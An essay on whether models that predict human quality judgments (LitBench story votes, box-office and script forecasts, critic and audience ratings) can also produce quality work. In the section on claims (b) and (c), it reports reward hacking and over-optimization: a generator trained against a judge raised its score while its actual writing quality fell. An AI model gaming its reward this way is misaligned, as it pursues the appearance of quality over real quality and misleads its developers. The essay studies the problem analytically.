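# Does accurately predicting human judgments of quality confer the ability to produce quality?

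## What it means to judge quality and what it means to produce it

A learned judge of quality is a computer model that predicts how people will judge a piece of work, as measured by a rating, a choice between two texts, a film's box-office revenue or a paper's citation count. Researchers train these judges on past judgments. Some use them for evaluation, to save the cost of asking people. Others use them for production, either to pick the best of many drafts or to score the drafts of a second model, the generator, which learns to raise its score. Production is the more ambitious use because it rests on the assumption that whatever lets a model recognise good work can also help to make it.

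On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in response to a prompt, and other users upvote them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories and trained language models to judge which story in each pair had won more votes. Their best judge gives each story a single score. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the story with more votes got the higher score, was 78% on 2,480 pairs of more recent stories, against 50% for guessing. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the story with more votes, a singer bows to applause and then reaches for the shampoo; in the other, Satan finally beats God, in a white room in an asylum.

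Fein and colleagues then tested the judge on machine-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked the stories by the judge's score, and showed the top and bottom story for each prompt to ten to thirteen paid readers. The readers chose the top-scored story 56.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance, even though these pairs had the widest gap in scores. This figure is not strictly comparable with the judge's accuracy on human-written stories. A vote count pools many opinions, while the 56.4% counts each reader's choice separately, and stories from one model probably differ less from each other than stories by dozens of Reddit users. Still, a judge's accuracy on human work seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on a generator's output.

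### Three claims inside one question

The question "Can a good judge produce good work?" combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

Claim (a) is that a model that judges writing well will also write well when asked. It applies only to models that can do both, such as a chat model that can compare two stories and also write one. It doesn't apply to the Reddit-trained judge, which outputs only a number. Even where (a) holds, the ability to judge need not be what makes the model write well, because training on a wide range of text might improve both abilities separately.

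Claim (b) is that a system combining a good judge with a search over candidates yields good work. The generator only has to write well sometimes, as long as the judge can identify when it does. The generator's coverage is how much probability it already gives to good works, and with no coverage there is nothing good to select. The 56.4% result bears on (b) only indirectly, because it compares the top-scored story with the worst of 64. Someone who relies on selection wants to know whether the top-scored story beats an ordinary draft from the same model, and that margin is presumably smaller.

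Claim (c) is that using a good judge as a training signal produces a generator that writes well even without the judge. This requires more of the judge than (b) does, because the generator changes in response to the scores, and the judge has to stay accurate on texts increasingly unlike those it learned from. Fein and colleagues expect judges like theirs to guide and improve future writing systems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against Fein and colleagues' judge. The judge's score kept rising while the generator's performance on a separate writing benchmark declined.

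### Predicting a verdict and being right about quality

The LitBench judge predicts upvotes, which Fein and colleagues say can reflect humour, the time of posting, social dynamics and an author's existing reputation. In the preprint of the same paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) add that Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged, so the data reflect the consensus of those groups.

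To clean up the votes, they dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar upvote counts. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, so that longer exposure could not explain its lead. The longer story won in 65.25% of the pairs, so a judge that only counted words would have been right about two times in three. They pruned the data until length no longer predicted the winner. A judge they trained without this length filter was strongly biased towards the longer story.

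Length shows why the ability to predict quality may not bring the ability to produce it. Longer stories tended to win on this forum, so a forecaster can use length to predict the winner. But a generator can add words without adding whatever readers liked in the longer stories, and length then stops being a reliable clue. A feature that raises the judge's score without making the work better for people is an artifact.

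Votes still provide some evidence about writing. Fein and colleagues fitted a model much simpler than the judge to a few dozen machine-extracted features of the stories, and it picked the winner in 61.2% of pairs. Inner reflection by the protagonist and witty or dark dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long stretches of world-building counted against it. A creative writing teacher would recognise those categories. But the judge's skill mostly did not carry over to other people's standards. On five benchmarks built largely from AI-written drafts and edits to them, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

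Their prompts for off-the-shelf chat models also show the ambiguity. One has the model compare two stories for imagery, tension and insight, and another has it predict which story would get more upvotes from the Reddit community. A human critic could predict the upvotes correctly while thinking the more popular story was worse.

From here on, quality means the considered verdict of readers, viewers or specialists who have taken in the whole work and whose opinions were not used to train the judge. This last condition matters because if good fiction meant whatever the judge scores highly, any generator that raised the score would be a good writer by definition. The standard does not settle whose verdict should count when people disagree, as they often do.

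### Turning comparisons into a score

Most trained judges of this kind rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version in current use. Each work $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$$

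When two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a text's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. To train the judge, researchers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and show it pairs in which people chose one text, $c$, and rejected the other, $r$. Training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the two texts' scores, by pushing the chosen text's score above the rejected one's. When such a score is used to train or steer a generator, the judge is called a reward model.

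Adding ten points to every score changes none of the formula's predictions, so a high score means that a work is likely to beat the others, not that it is good. Two dreadful stories can have very different scores. And because each work gets a single score, the model can only average the preferences of two groups of readers with opposite tastes.

An ordinary language model can also judge writing without such training, given instructions and the competing texts. The prompt in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert judge of creative writing. It lists eight criteria, including originality, plot and the avoidance of clichés, and warns that longer, over-complicated stories are not necessarily better. The order of the texts affects these judges' verdicts, so testers commonly run each pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026) does this for all 2,480 LitBench comparisons and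 averages the results. In the original LitBench tests, the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Having the judges that Fein and colleagues had trained write out reasons first lowered their accuracy to 72%.

### Turning a score into work

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the generator, scores them all and keeps the top one. *StoryAlign* (2026) has a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write 16 stories per prompt and uses various reward models to choose among them. The stories picked by its own reward models scored best, but a separate automatic method did the scoring, so the result doesn't show that readers preferred them. Best-of-N does not change the generator, since it is, as Lambert points out, a way of sampling.

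Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. In the variant that Baldo and colleagues use, the generator writes a group of 16 responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. The training program subtracts the group's average from every score. It then adjusts the generator's weights to make responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable, and moves on to the next batch. The generator learns only from its own attempts and their scores, without being shown good stories to copy.

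Left alone, this process can carry the generator a long way from sensible prose, so practitioners usually charge it for moving. In Lambert's notation, training looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the generator as it stood before training, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The second term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

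$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a generator opens half its stories with dialogue and half with description, and after training opens nine in ten with dialogue. Counting only that choice, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. If it instead always used an opening that originally had a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence would be 13.8. So the penalty is largest when the generator adopts something it would hardly ever have written before. This is a sensible precaution against gibberish, but it also discourages novel writing, good or bad.

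The same measure applies to best-of-N, because the selected stories follow a different distribution from the raw drafts, though reinforcement learning typically moves the output much farther. Lambert writes that as the output moves, the judge's score and the real quality tend to rise together for a while, then quality falls as the score keeps rising. This later stage is over-optimization, which Lambert considers unavoidable when the score comes from a learned model. In mathematics and programming, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test, which withstand much longer training. Baldo and colleagues argue that learned preferences remain valuable for creative writing and counselling, where nobody can write such a test.

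### Kant on taste and genius

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant assigned judging and making to different powers of the mind. He says in section 48 that judging a beautiful object takes taste, while producing one in the fine arts takes genius, an inborn talent for making things for which no definite rule can be given. Taste is "merely a critical, not a productive faculty", and a dinner table or a sermon can satisfy it without being fine art. Kant had already observed that the anatomist Petrus Camper described very exactly how the best shoe must be made but doubtless could not have made one. He also thought that artists cannot explain their ability, and that Homer could not have shown how his ideas came together because he did not know.

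Kant rejects claim (a). He thinks some actual works show genius without taste and others show taste without genius, like a poem that is pretty and elegant but soulless.

Kant's description of an artist at work is closer to claim (b). The artist first trains his taste on many examples, then makes repeated and often laborious attempts until he finds a form that satisfies it. Kant calls this process slow, even painful, and expressly denies that it is a matter of inspiration. The artist both generates and selects, but only the form of the work comes about this way. Genius has to supply the material, and taste has to discipline genius because originality can also produce original nonsense. In section 50, Kant writes that taste "clips its wings", and that if the two conflict and one must be sacrificed, it should be some of the genius. This may surprise readers who know him mainly through the Romantics.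 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* says his account of genius became a basic pillar for them.

Kant offers less support for claim (c). He says great works can rouse a talent that a pupil already has, but no set of precepts will teach anyone to write true poetry.

It is hard to know how much weight to give Kant's argument today. He argues from a definition of fine art, not from experiments, and the artist he has in mind has only one lifetime of attempts. A generator can produce thousands of drafts in an afternoon and a judge can score every one, so the process he describes as slow and painful becomes quick, although recognising a solution is still not the same as finding one (the P versus NP problem concerns how far apart the two are in computation). But the LitBench judge is narrower than taste in Kant's sense. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading,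 a person who calls something beautiful expects others to agree, although no objective property of the thing makes it beautiful. The LitBench judge estimates a tally of upvotes, which would not settle whether that expectation was justified.

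## What box-office forecasts predict and what a film-maker can take from them

Box-office revenue is harder to dismiss than a count of upvotes because people pay to see a film. Researchers have been forecasting it since at least the 1990s, and some of their forecasts are accurate. But the accurate ones are mostly made once the film is finished. Forecasts made earlier, when a film-maker could still change something, are less accurate.

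Many of these studies report R², the share of the variation in revenue from film to film that a forecast accounts for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and a perfect forecast gives 1.

### Forecasts that use the audience's own behaviour

The highest accuracy figures come from forecasts that no one could have made in advance. *Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (Xie, 2025) reports an R² of 0.95 for opening-weekend revenue on a dataset of 5,840 films. The inputs include about 300,000 IMDb audience reviews, which people write after seeing the film. Xie suggests using the framework throughout production, starting with the evaluation of scripts, but no audience reviews exist at that stage.

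Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui's (2024) forecast in *Data-Driven Portfolio Management for Motion Pictures Industry* has the same problem. It is meant to help distributors choose projects, yet it uses each film's IMDb score and number of votes, which come after release. They also gave ChatGPT the year of release and had it rate the fame of the director, writer and lead actor at that time from 0 to 10. They concede that no human expert could do this without being influenced by what the person did later, and surely the same is true of a language model. A director who became famous because of a film may get a high fame score in the forecast for that film.

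Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (2012), in *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success based on Wikipedia Activity*, came closer to a real forecast. They found Wikipedia articles for 312 of the 535 films shown in American cinemas in 2010. For each article, they counted page views, edits and editors up to a given day, and added the number of cinemas showing the film. They then fitted a linear regression to nine-tenths of the films and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every film had been tested. Using data available about a month before release, the model predicted opening-weekend revenue with an R² of 0.77.

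Page views alone predicted revenue about as well as the benchmark, which was the number of cinemas alone, and the two together did much better. The number of cinemas is the opening-weekend figure, which a distributor may not have settled a month earlier, so 0.77 may be a little too high. The forecasts were close for *Iron Man 2*, *Toy Story 3* and *Inception*. They were poor for smaller films such as *Never Let Me Go*, and for some very unpopular films the predicted revenue was negative.

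Language models can forecast a film's popularity without data on audience interest in that film. In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Llama models rank new films on a large streaming platform by future popularity among subscribers, not by box-office revenue. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not recall which ones had succeeded. The baseline ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of the 100 most popular titles in the preceding weeks.

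Given only the genre, the largest model ranked the most popular film first 80% less often than the baseline did. Given a synopsis, content ratings, mood and character types as well, it still did so 17% less often. When Agah and colleagues added the cast, crew and awards, it did so 28% more often. These percentages are relative to the baseline's score, so 28% more could mean 26% correct against the baseline's 20%, or 77% against 60%. Either way, the model beat the baseline only when it was given information about who made the film as well as what it was about.

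### Forecasts made before anyone commits money

Investors need a forecast before a film has a trailer or a Wikipedia article. *Early Predictions of Movie Success* (Lash and Zhao, 2015) therefore uses only information available while a film is being planned. The inputs include the past earnings of the actors and director, who had worked with whom, how well the cast's experience matched the genre, topics extracted from a plot synopsis, and the planned release season. The sample was 2,506 films from 2000 to 2010, excluding sequels, remakes and franchise films.

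The forecasts predict return on investment, meaning revenue minus budget, divided by budget. *Evan Almighty* took $100 million but cost $175 million to make, while *Super Troopers* took $18.5 million on a budget of $3 million. Across the sample, the correlation between revenue and return was only 0.077. A judge trained to predict revenue would therefore favour quite different films from one trained to predict return, and critics' scores could produce a third ranking.

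Lash and Zhao called a film successful if its return was in the top 30%. Their best model classified 83.4% of films correctly, against 70.2% and 72.4% for two models adapted from earlier research. Calling every film a failure would have been right 70% of the time, so the earlier models did little better than that. The new model identified 57.5% of the successes, and 82% of the films it predicted would succeed did so. Without Lash and Zhao's new features, which include past profits and plot topics, accuracy fell to 67.5%.

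This is a large improvement, but the study used ordinary cross-validation, which lets a model learn from films released after the one it is forecasting. A forecast for a 2003 film could therefore draw on results from 2008, which an investor would not have had at the time.

### What the script adds

The figures so far combine the effect of the writing with the effects of the money and people around it. Suppose, for example, that a forecast explains 80% of the variance in revenue. Budget, franchise and number of screens account for 75 percentage points, and the script independently accounts for the other 5. Almost all of the forecast's success would then come from factors other than the writing.

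But among films alike in budget, franchise and screens, only 25 points of variance in revenue are left, and the script explains 5 of them. That fifth is equivalent to a correlation of $\sqrt{5/25} \approx 0.45$ between the script's score and the remaining differences in revenue. The script therefore explains far less than the 80%, but it is more useful than 5 points suggests to someone choosing between otherwise similar projects.

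*Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2010) is the closest real counterpart. It used the shooting scripts of 200 films released from 1995 to 2006. Three readers trained in film studies classified each script by genre and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the hero has a weakness or the ending is a surprise. Software counted words, scenes and lines of dialogue. The forecast combined these data with the production budget, which alone explained 48% of the variance in the logarithm of revenue.

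On films left out of the fitting, the average squared error was 0.941 with the budget alone and 0.870 with the script added, a reduction of 7.5%. In the example, the budget accounts for about 47 points and the script about 4. Among films with the same budget, the 7.5% reduction corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27. The typical error shrinks from a factor of about 2.6 to about 2.5, so a film with a forecast of $40 million could easily take $16 million or $100 million.

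The script's contribution also depended heavily on how it was used. Word frequencies alone made the forecast slightly worse than budget alone. So did an ordinary linear regression on all the variables, with an error of 1.071, presumably because 200 films are too few to estimate so many effects. The successful method averaged over many small decision trees, which can pick up combinations such as a surprise ending that helps in one genre and hurts in another.

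The size of a reported improvement therefore depends on what the forecast is compared with. *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2014) forecasts revenue by comparing a new script with those of earlier films, and reports a squared error 29% lower than that of benchmark methods. This doesn't necessarily mean that using the script reduces the error of a budget-only forecast by 29%. In the 2010 results, the same forecast beats budget alone by 7.5% and the linear regression by 19%.

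Their first study, *From Storyline to Box Office* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2006), used long plot summaries that viewers had posted online, because only 52 scripts were available for its sample of 281 films. They fitted the forecast to 200 films and tested it on the other 81. The squared error was 0.752, against 0.830 for assuming that every film earns the average return. Eliashberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may describe a film they enjoyed differently from one they did not, so the summaries may have hinted at whether viewers liked the film. When they later applied the same method to the 200 real scripts, its error was 0.946, no better than a forecast from budget alone.

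Companies now sell script forecasts to the public. The founders of Quilty, an AI tool that costs $49.99 a script, say it lets film-makers and financiers proceed with greater confidence. In 2026, TheWrap, an entertainment news site, tried it on the scripts of four released films. *Christy*, which grossed $2.3 million on a budget of $15 million, got the highest overall score, 71. *Barbie*, which grossed $1.44 billion, got 70, followed by *Sinners* with 69 and *Die Hard* with 63. *Christy* also scored higher than *Barbie* on commercial viability, 61 to 57.

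Four films chosen without a strict method cannot establish how accurate the tool is. The tool also assumed release in 2027 or 2028, which put *Die Hard* at a disadvantage, and one of the founders says it removes identifying information, so it may not have been able to account for Barbie's fame. Still, the company would need to show results on a large set of films made after their scripts were scored, because individual successes or failures are not enough to judge the tool.

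### Features that predict and features that cause

A film-maker wants to know how changing a feature of a film would change its revenue, but a forecast only estimates the revenue to expect from a film known to have that feature. For example, page views of a film's Wikipedia article predict revenue because people who are interested in a film both look it up and buy tickets. Hiring people to reload the article would raise the forecast without increasing ticket sales.

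The number of screens is a more awkward case because it does have some effect. A film showing in 50 cinemas cannot earn $100 million in a weekend. But distributors book more screens for films they expect to do well, so the number of screens also contains their own forecast. A small invented model separates the two. Let $A$ be a film's appeal, $S$ its number of screens and $R$ its revenue, each in suitable units:

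$$S = A + u, \qquad R = A + bS + e$$

Here $u$ is the distributor's error in judging appeal, $e$ is luck, and $b$ is the true effect of an extra unit of screens. If the errors are unrelated to appeal and to each other, a regression of revenue on screens finds a slope of

$$b + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and distributors judge appeal fairly well, so that the variance of $u$ is a quarter of the variance of $A$. The slope is then 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A forecaster who sees one more unit of screens is right to expect one more unit of revenue, but a distributor who adds a unit of screens to the same film gains only 0.2. More data of the same kind will not close this gap, because the regression correctly estimates how revenue differs between films with different numbers of screens, not the effect of adding screens to a given film.

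Budgets and star teams presumably work in a similar way. Studios spend more on films they expect to earn more. In one of Lash and Zhao's regressions, the feature with the largest positive weight was the average profit of earlier films that the director had made with members of the cast. Lash and Zhao propose "what-if" analysis, in which an investor changes the cast, the plot or the release date and sees how the predicted chance of profit changes. This treats every predictor as a cause of profit. But a director and actor with a profitable record may attract better scripts and more marketing, and hiring them for a weak script would not provide either. The analysis may still be useful for comparing real projects, but its predictions about hypothetical ones need separate evidence.

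Some predictors in the script studies plainly give a film-maker no way to raise a film's earnings. In the 2010 sample, films with longer titles tended to earn more, but title length probably doesn't explain the success of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, which was one of them. In the 2006 study, one of the three features that the forecasting trees used most often was the share of passive sentences in a viewer's summary of the film, as measured by Microsoft Word's grammar checker. Nobody making the film could have changed those sentences.

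Conversely, a feature can be essential to a good film but useless for forecasting because nearly every film in the sample has it, and this may matter more to a writer. Readers in the study by Eliashberg and colleagues said that the main characters act logically 99% of the time and that the hero attracts sympathy 98% of the time. A forecast fitted to these scripts is therefore based on almost no examples of characters behaving senselessly, a mistake that a generator might make often.

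To find out what effect the writing has, researchers need cases in which the writing changes and other things stay fixed, as in advertising data where only the text varies. Such cases are rare in film because a studio doesn't release the same film with two different second acts.

### How far anyone could predict a hit

Better data and larger models may eventually extract much more from a script, but two older lines of research suggest a rough limit.

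De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, analysed more than 2,000 films and found that revenues have a heavy upper tail, meaning that a few films earn so much that they dominate any average. The usual description is a Pareto law, in which the probability of earning more than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the variance measured in a sample does not converge as the sample grows. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the top 1% of films would earn about 22% of all revenue. De Vany and Walls concluded that revenue forecasts have no precision and that star power does not remove the risk.

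That conclusion is too strong as a general claim. A heavy tail describes how much films' revenues differ, and a forecaster with good information may still know which films will be in the tail. Mestyán and colleagues forecast several of the biggest hits of 2010 a month ahead. Many forecasters also work with the logarithm of revenue, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

When a studio is deciding whether to make a film, a revenue forecast can be too imprecise to show whether the film will recover its budget. Eliashberg and colleagues applied their 2010 method to two unproduced scripts for an independent company. For the first, with a planned budget of $15 million, the 90% range for American box-office revenue ran from $0.6 million to $39.1 million. For the second, at $50 million, it ran from $2.8 million to $182.9 million. If the studio keeps 55% of ticket sales, as they assume, the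 films would need to take about $27 million and $91 million to recover their budgets. Those amounts are well inside the ranges but above the average forecasts of $19.4 million and $87.2 million.

Some of this uncertainty may arise because audience members influence one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested this idea in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers, who chose which songs to hear, rated them and could download them free.

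The site randomly assigned each participant to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while those in a world also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so if different songs became popular in different worlds, the songs themselves could not be the cause. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed them from most to least downloaded, which strengthened the influence of earlier choices.

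Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal, with popular songs becoming more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads varied more from one world to another. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads in the independent group. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts (2007), in the New York Times Magazine article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, gives the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

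So a judge that measured every song's appeal perfectly would still have failed to predict the charts. Film revenue differs from free downloads by teenagers, because cinema tickets cost money and studios advertise heavily before anyone can see what others are watching. But early viewers tell others about a film, and each film gets only one release. The Reddit votes in LitBench probably also reflect some of this luck, because people can see a story's score before voting on it.

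If luck of this kind is unrelated to the content of the works, it cancels out over enough examples, and a judge can learn more about appeal than its accuracy on individual works suggests. But if the content also shows which works are likely to get an early push, a judge trained on sales could learn to recognise the sort of film that studios promote, and attribute the effect of the promotion to the film itself.

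### Choosing among scripts with a weak signal

A producer could reply that even an imprecise revenue forecast is useful, because a studio has many scripts and benefits if it chooses among them somewhat better than it does now.

In 2006, Eliashberg and colleagues ranked the 81 held-out films by predicted return and imagined a studio that made only the top 30. If the studio's income was 55% of American ticket sales, those 30 films would have returned 5.1% on a total budget of just over $1 billion. Random sets of 30 would have lost 18.6% on average. The advantage held however many films they selected.

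The forecast's accuracy was modest. It correctly placed 61.7% of the films above or below the median return, but identified only 16 of the 41 films above the median. However, it predicted success for just 22 films and was right about 73% of them. A producer who can fund only a few films can accept missing most of the successful ones. The bigger concerns are that the result rests on viewers' summaries and one set of 81 films, and that the method later failed to predict returns better than budget alone.

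The 2010 forecast is better evidence, and the correlation of 0.27 allows a rough calculation. If scores and the logarithm of revenue follow bell curves, the probability that the higher-scored of two scripts earns more is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This gives about 59% for two scripts with equal budgets, compared with 65% in the invented example, where the correlation was 0.45. A studio that took the highest-scored of ten scripts with equal budgets could expect typical revenue about 50% higher than if it picked one at random. That increase would easily cover the cost of the readers for a company spending tens of millions on each film.

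So the reply seems right if the correlation holds for the scripts the studio is choosing among, which is uncertain. Eliashberg and colleagues estimate that more than 15,000 screenplays are registered each year in the United States and around 700 films are made, and the forecasts were trained only on produced films. Eliashberg and colleagues think this is a minor problem because studios chose scripts using only readers' intuition. But the scripts that intuition filtered out may have faults that are rare among produced films, and the forecasts cannot account for how much those faults reduce earnings. On the other hand, any signal found among produced films adds to whatever the studios' readers had already noticed, so even a small one is more impressive.

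The calculation also assumes that nobody wrote the scripts to get a high score. Eliashberg and colleagues respond to the objection that their method would encourage formulaic writing by saying that it identifies only structural regularities and leaves room for creativity within them. They cite research in which people produced more creative advertisements after learning a set of templates. Their answer is plausible for some of their questions. For example, making the hero's obstacles grow through the story is sound advice, and a writer can follow it in many ways.

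A writer is less likely to learn from the forecast which advice to follow. Most script features in the 2010 study had their effects in combination with others, and the charts of their separate effects were mostly flat. The readers also disagreed about some of the qualities that a writer would most like to get right. They mostly agreed on whether a story had a strong villain, with a kappa of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But they agreed almost no more than chance would produce on whether the premise was important to audiences, with a kappa of 0.01.

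## Whose verdict the judge learns: critics, audiences and expert readers

Whoever trains a judge on people's verdicts must first decide which people to ask. The horror sequel *Five Nights at Freddy's 2* took more than $60 million in its opening weekend in December 2025, about twice its budget. Only 12% of its 81 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive at the time, as Follows noted in *What types of films are critic-proof?* (2025). *Regretting You*, a drama from the same year, pleased 29% of critics and 85% of audience members, according to Looper's *2025 Movies That Critics Were Totally Wrong About*. A judge trained on reviews would score both films low, while one trained on ticket sales would score *Five Nights at Freddy's 2* higher and one trained on audience ratings would score *Regretting You* higher.

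### How closely critics and audiences agree

Over a whole year of releases, critics and audiences agree far more than these two films suggest. Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, studied 219 films from 2000 and 192 from 2003. They took critics' average scores from Rotten Tomatoes and the average ratings that IMDb users gave in the first year or two. They measured popularity by the number of IMDb votes in a later period, and market success by an index of opening screens, American box-office revenue and video rentals. The correlations were similar in both years:

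| Measures compared | Films of 2000 | Films of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores and audience ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Critics' scores and number of votes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Critics' scores and market success | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Audience ratings and market success | −0.28 | −0.19 |

The formula used above for pairs of scripts turns these correlations into pairwise accuracies. A judge that reproduced the critics' scores perfectly would pick the film with the higher audience rating about 85% of the time, but the more successful film only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

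The audience's own ratings also fall slightly as market success rises, so the wider gap is between what people like and what they pay for. *The Data Science of Hollywood* (2018), a study of films' emotional arcs, similarly suggests that the highest-earning films may be those that attract the most attention, not those that audiences like best.

This negative correlation could arise even if being bad doesn't help a film sell, because a studio will open an expensive film on thousands of screens whatever its merits, while a small film probably needs admirers to reach cinemas at all. When Holbrook and Addis compared films with similar market success, the correlation between critics' scores and the number of later votes rose to about 0.55. They conclude that ordinary viewers have "good taste", but they define good taste as agreement with critics. The number of votes is also an odd measure of liking,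 because people vote on films they hated. The close match between critics' scores and audience ratings is better evidence, although some viewers will have read the reviews before rating the films.

Critics and audiences may be agreeing less than they used to. The film-industry analyst Stephen Follows compared critics' and IMDb users' scores for 10,449 films released in American cinemas from 2000 to 2019. The scores were strongly correlated, but the correlation fell fairly steadily over the period. Both groups put documentaries and historical films near the top and horror near the bottom. Critics favoured documentaries more than audiences did, and audiences rated action, thrillers and science fiction more favourably than critics did. Follows attributes part of the decline to a growing number of films in the genres that divide the groups, and part to increasing disagreement about low-budget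 films.

Critics may also affect the sales a judge learns from. In their study of the television critics Siskel and Ebert, Reinstein and Snyder (2005) use Eliashberg and Shugan's (1997) distinction between influence and prediction effects. Reviews have an influence effect if they change how many people see a film of a given quality, and a prediction effect if they correlate with sales only because both depend on quality.

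If reviews influence audiences, their effect should be greatest in the first weekend, before viewers have told their friends about the film. Eliashberg and Shugan found that reviews correlated with later and total takings but not with early ones, which suggests that critics mainly predict a film's success rather than influence it. *How Critical are Critical Reviews?* (2003) found that good and bad reviews both correlated with weekly revenue over eight weeks, so critics may also have some influence. To the extent that critics do sway audiences, a judge trained on sales indirectly learns some of the critics' taste.

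### People choose what they watch

Critics and audiences could have identical tastes and still give a film very different scores. *The 2026 Movies With the Biggest Difference in Rotten Tomatoes* (Singer, 2026) lists the 15 widest gaps between critic and audience scores that Singer could find that year, and the audience score is higher in most of them. Singer's explanation is that critics review a film because an editor assigns it or because they feel obliged to keep up, while the people who rate it on the site are often fans who want it to succeed.

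This effect is easy to underestimate. If 29% of all adults would enjoy *Regretting You*, the same share as among critics, and those people were 14 times as likely as everyone else to see and rate the film, its audience score would be 85%, as reported. That ratio is high, but perhaps plausible for an adaptation that readers of the novel had been waiting for. Critics are not a random sample of adults either, so differences in taste presumably account for some of the gap.

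An audience rating therefore estimates how much a film pleases the people who chose to watch it. A judge trained on such ratings cannot easily distinguish a film that most people would like from one that drives away everyone except its fans. It might learn, for example, that the fourth film in a series is better than the first, because only devoted fans are still watching by then. The Reddit votes behind LitBench have the same weakness, since users choose which stories to open.

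Researchers can remove this kind of selection by assigning the same works to experts and ordinary readers, and then see whether the two groups still disagree.

### The same passages, two verdicts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran the most informative test of this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and had them imitate 50 award-winning authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

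Three chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues paired each of the 150 human passages with a machine-written one. Three of the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 19 college-educated general readers compared each pair without knowing who had written what. In separate tasks, they picked the better-written passage and the one closer in style to a real passage by the author. Counting a later round on fine-tuned models, 516 general readers took part and the study collected 10,920 judgments.

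On writing quality, the experts chose the machine's passage 27% of the time on average across the three models, while the general readers chose it 57% of the time. On style, the experts again preferred the human imitations, and the general readers had no clear preference.

In one pair of passages imitating the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man emails everyone he knows to say that he is gay, and is faintly disappointed when nothing terrible happens. In GPT-4o's version, the following weeks stretch out like "an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and the passage ends by spelling out the anticlimax. All three experts preferred the human version and criticized GPT-4o's for awkward metaphors, overstatement and an ending that explained itself.

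Chakrabarty and colleagues cite some outside support for the general readers' preference for the machine's prose. In a *New York Times* quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones. But these majorities are modest and concern short passages read in isolation. A style that pleases for 400 words might grow tiresome over a novel.

### What changed the experts' verdict

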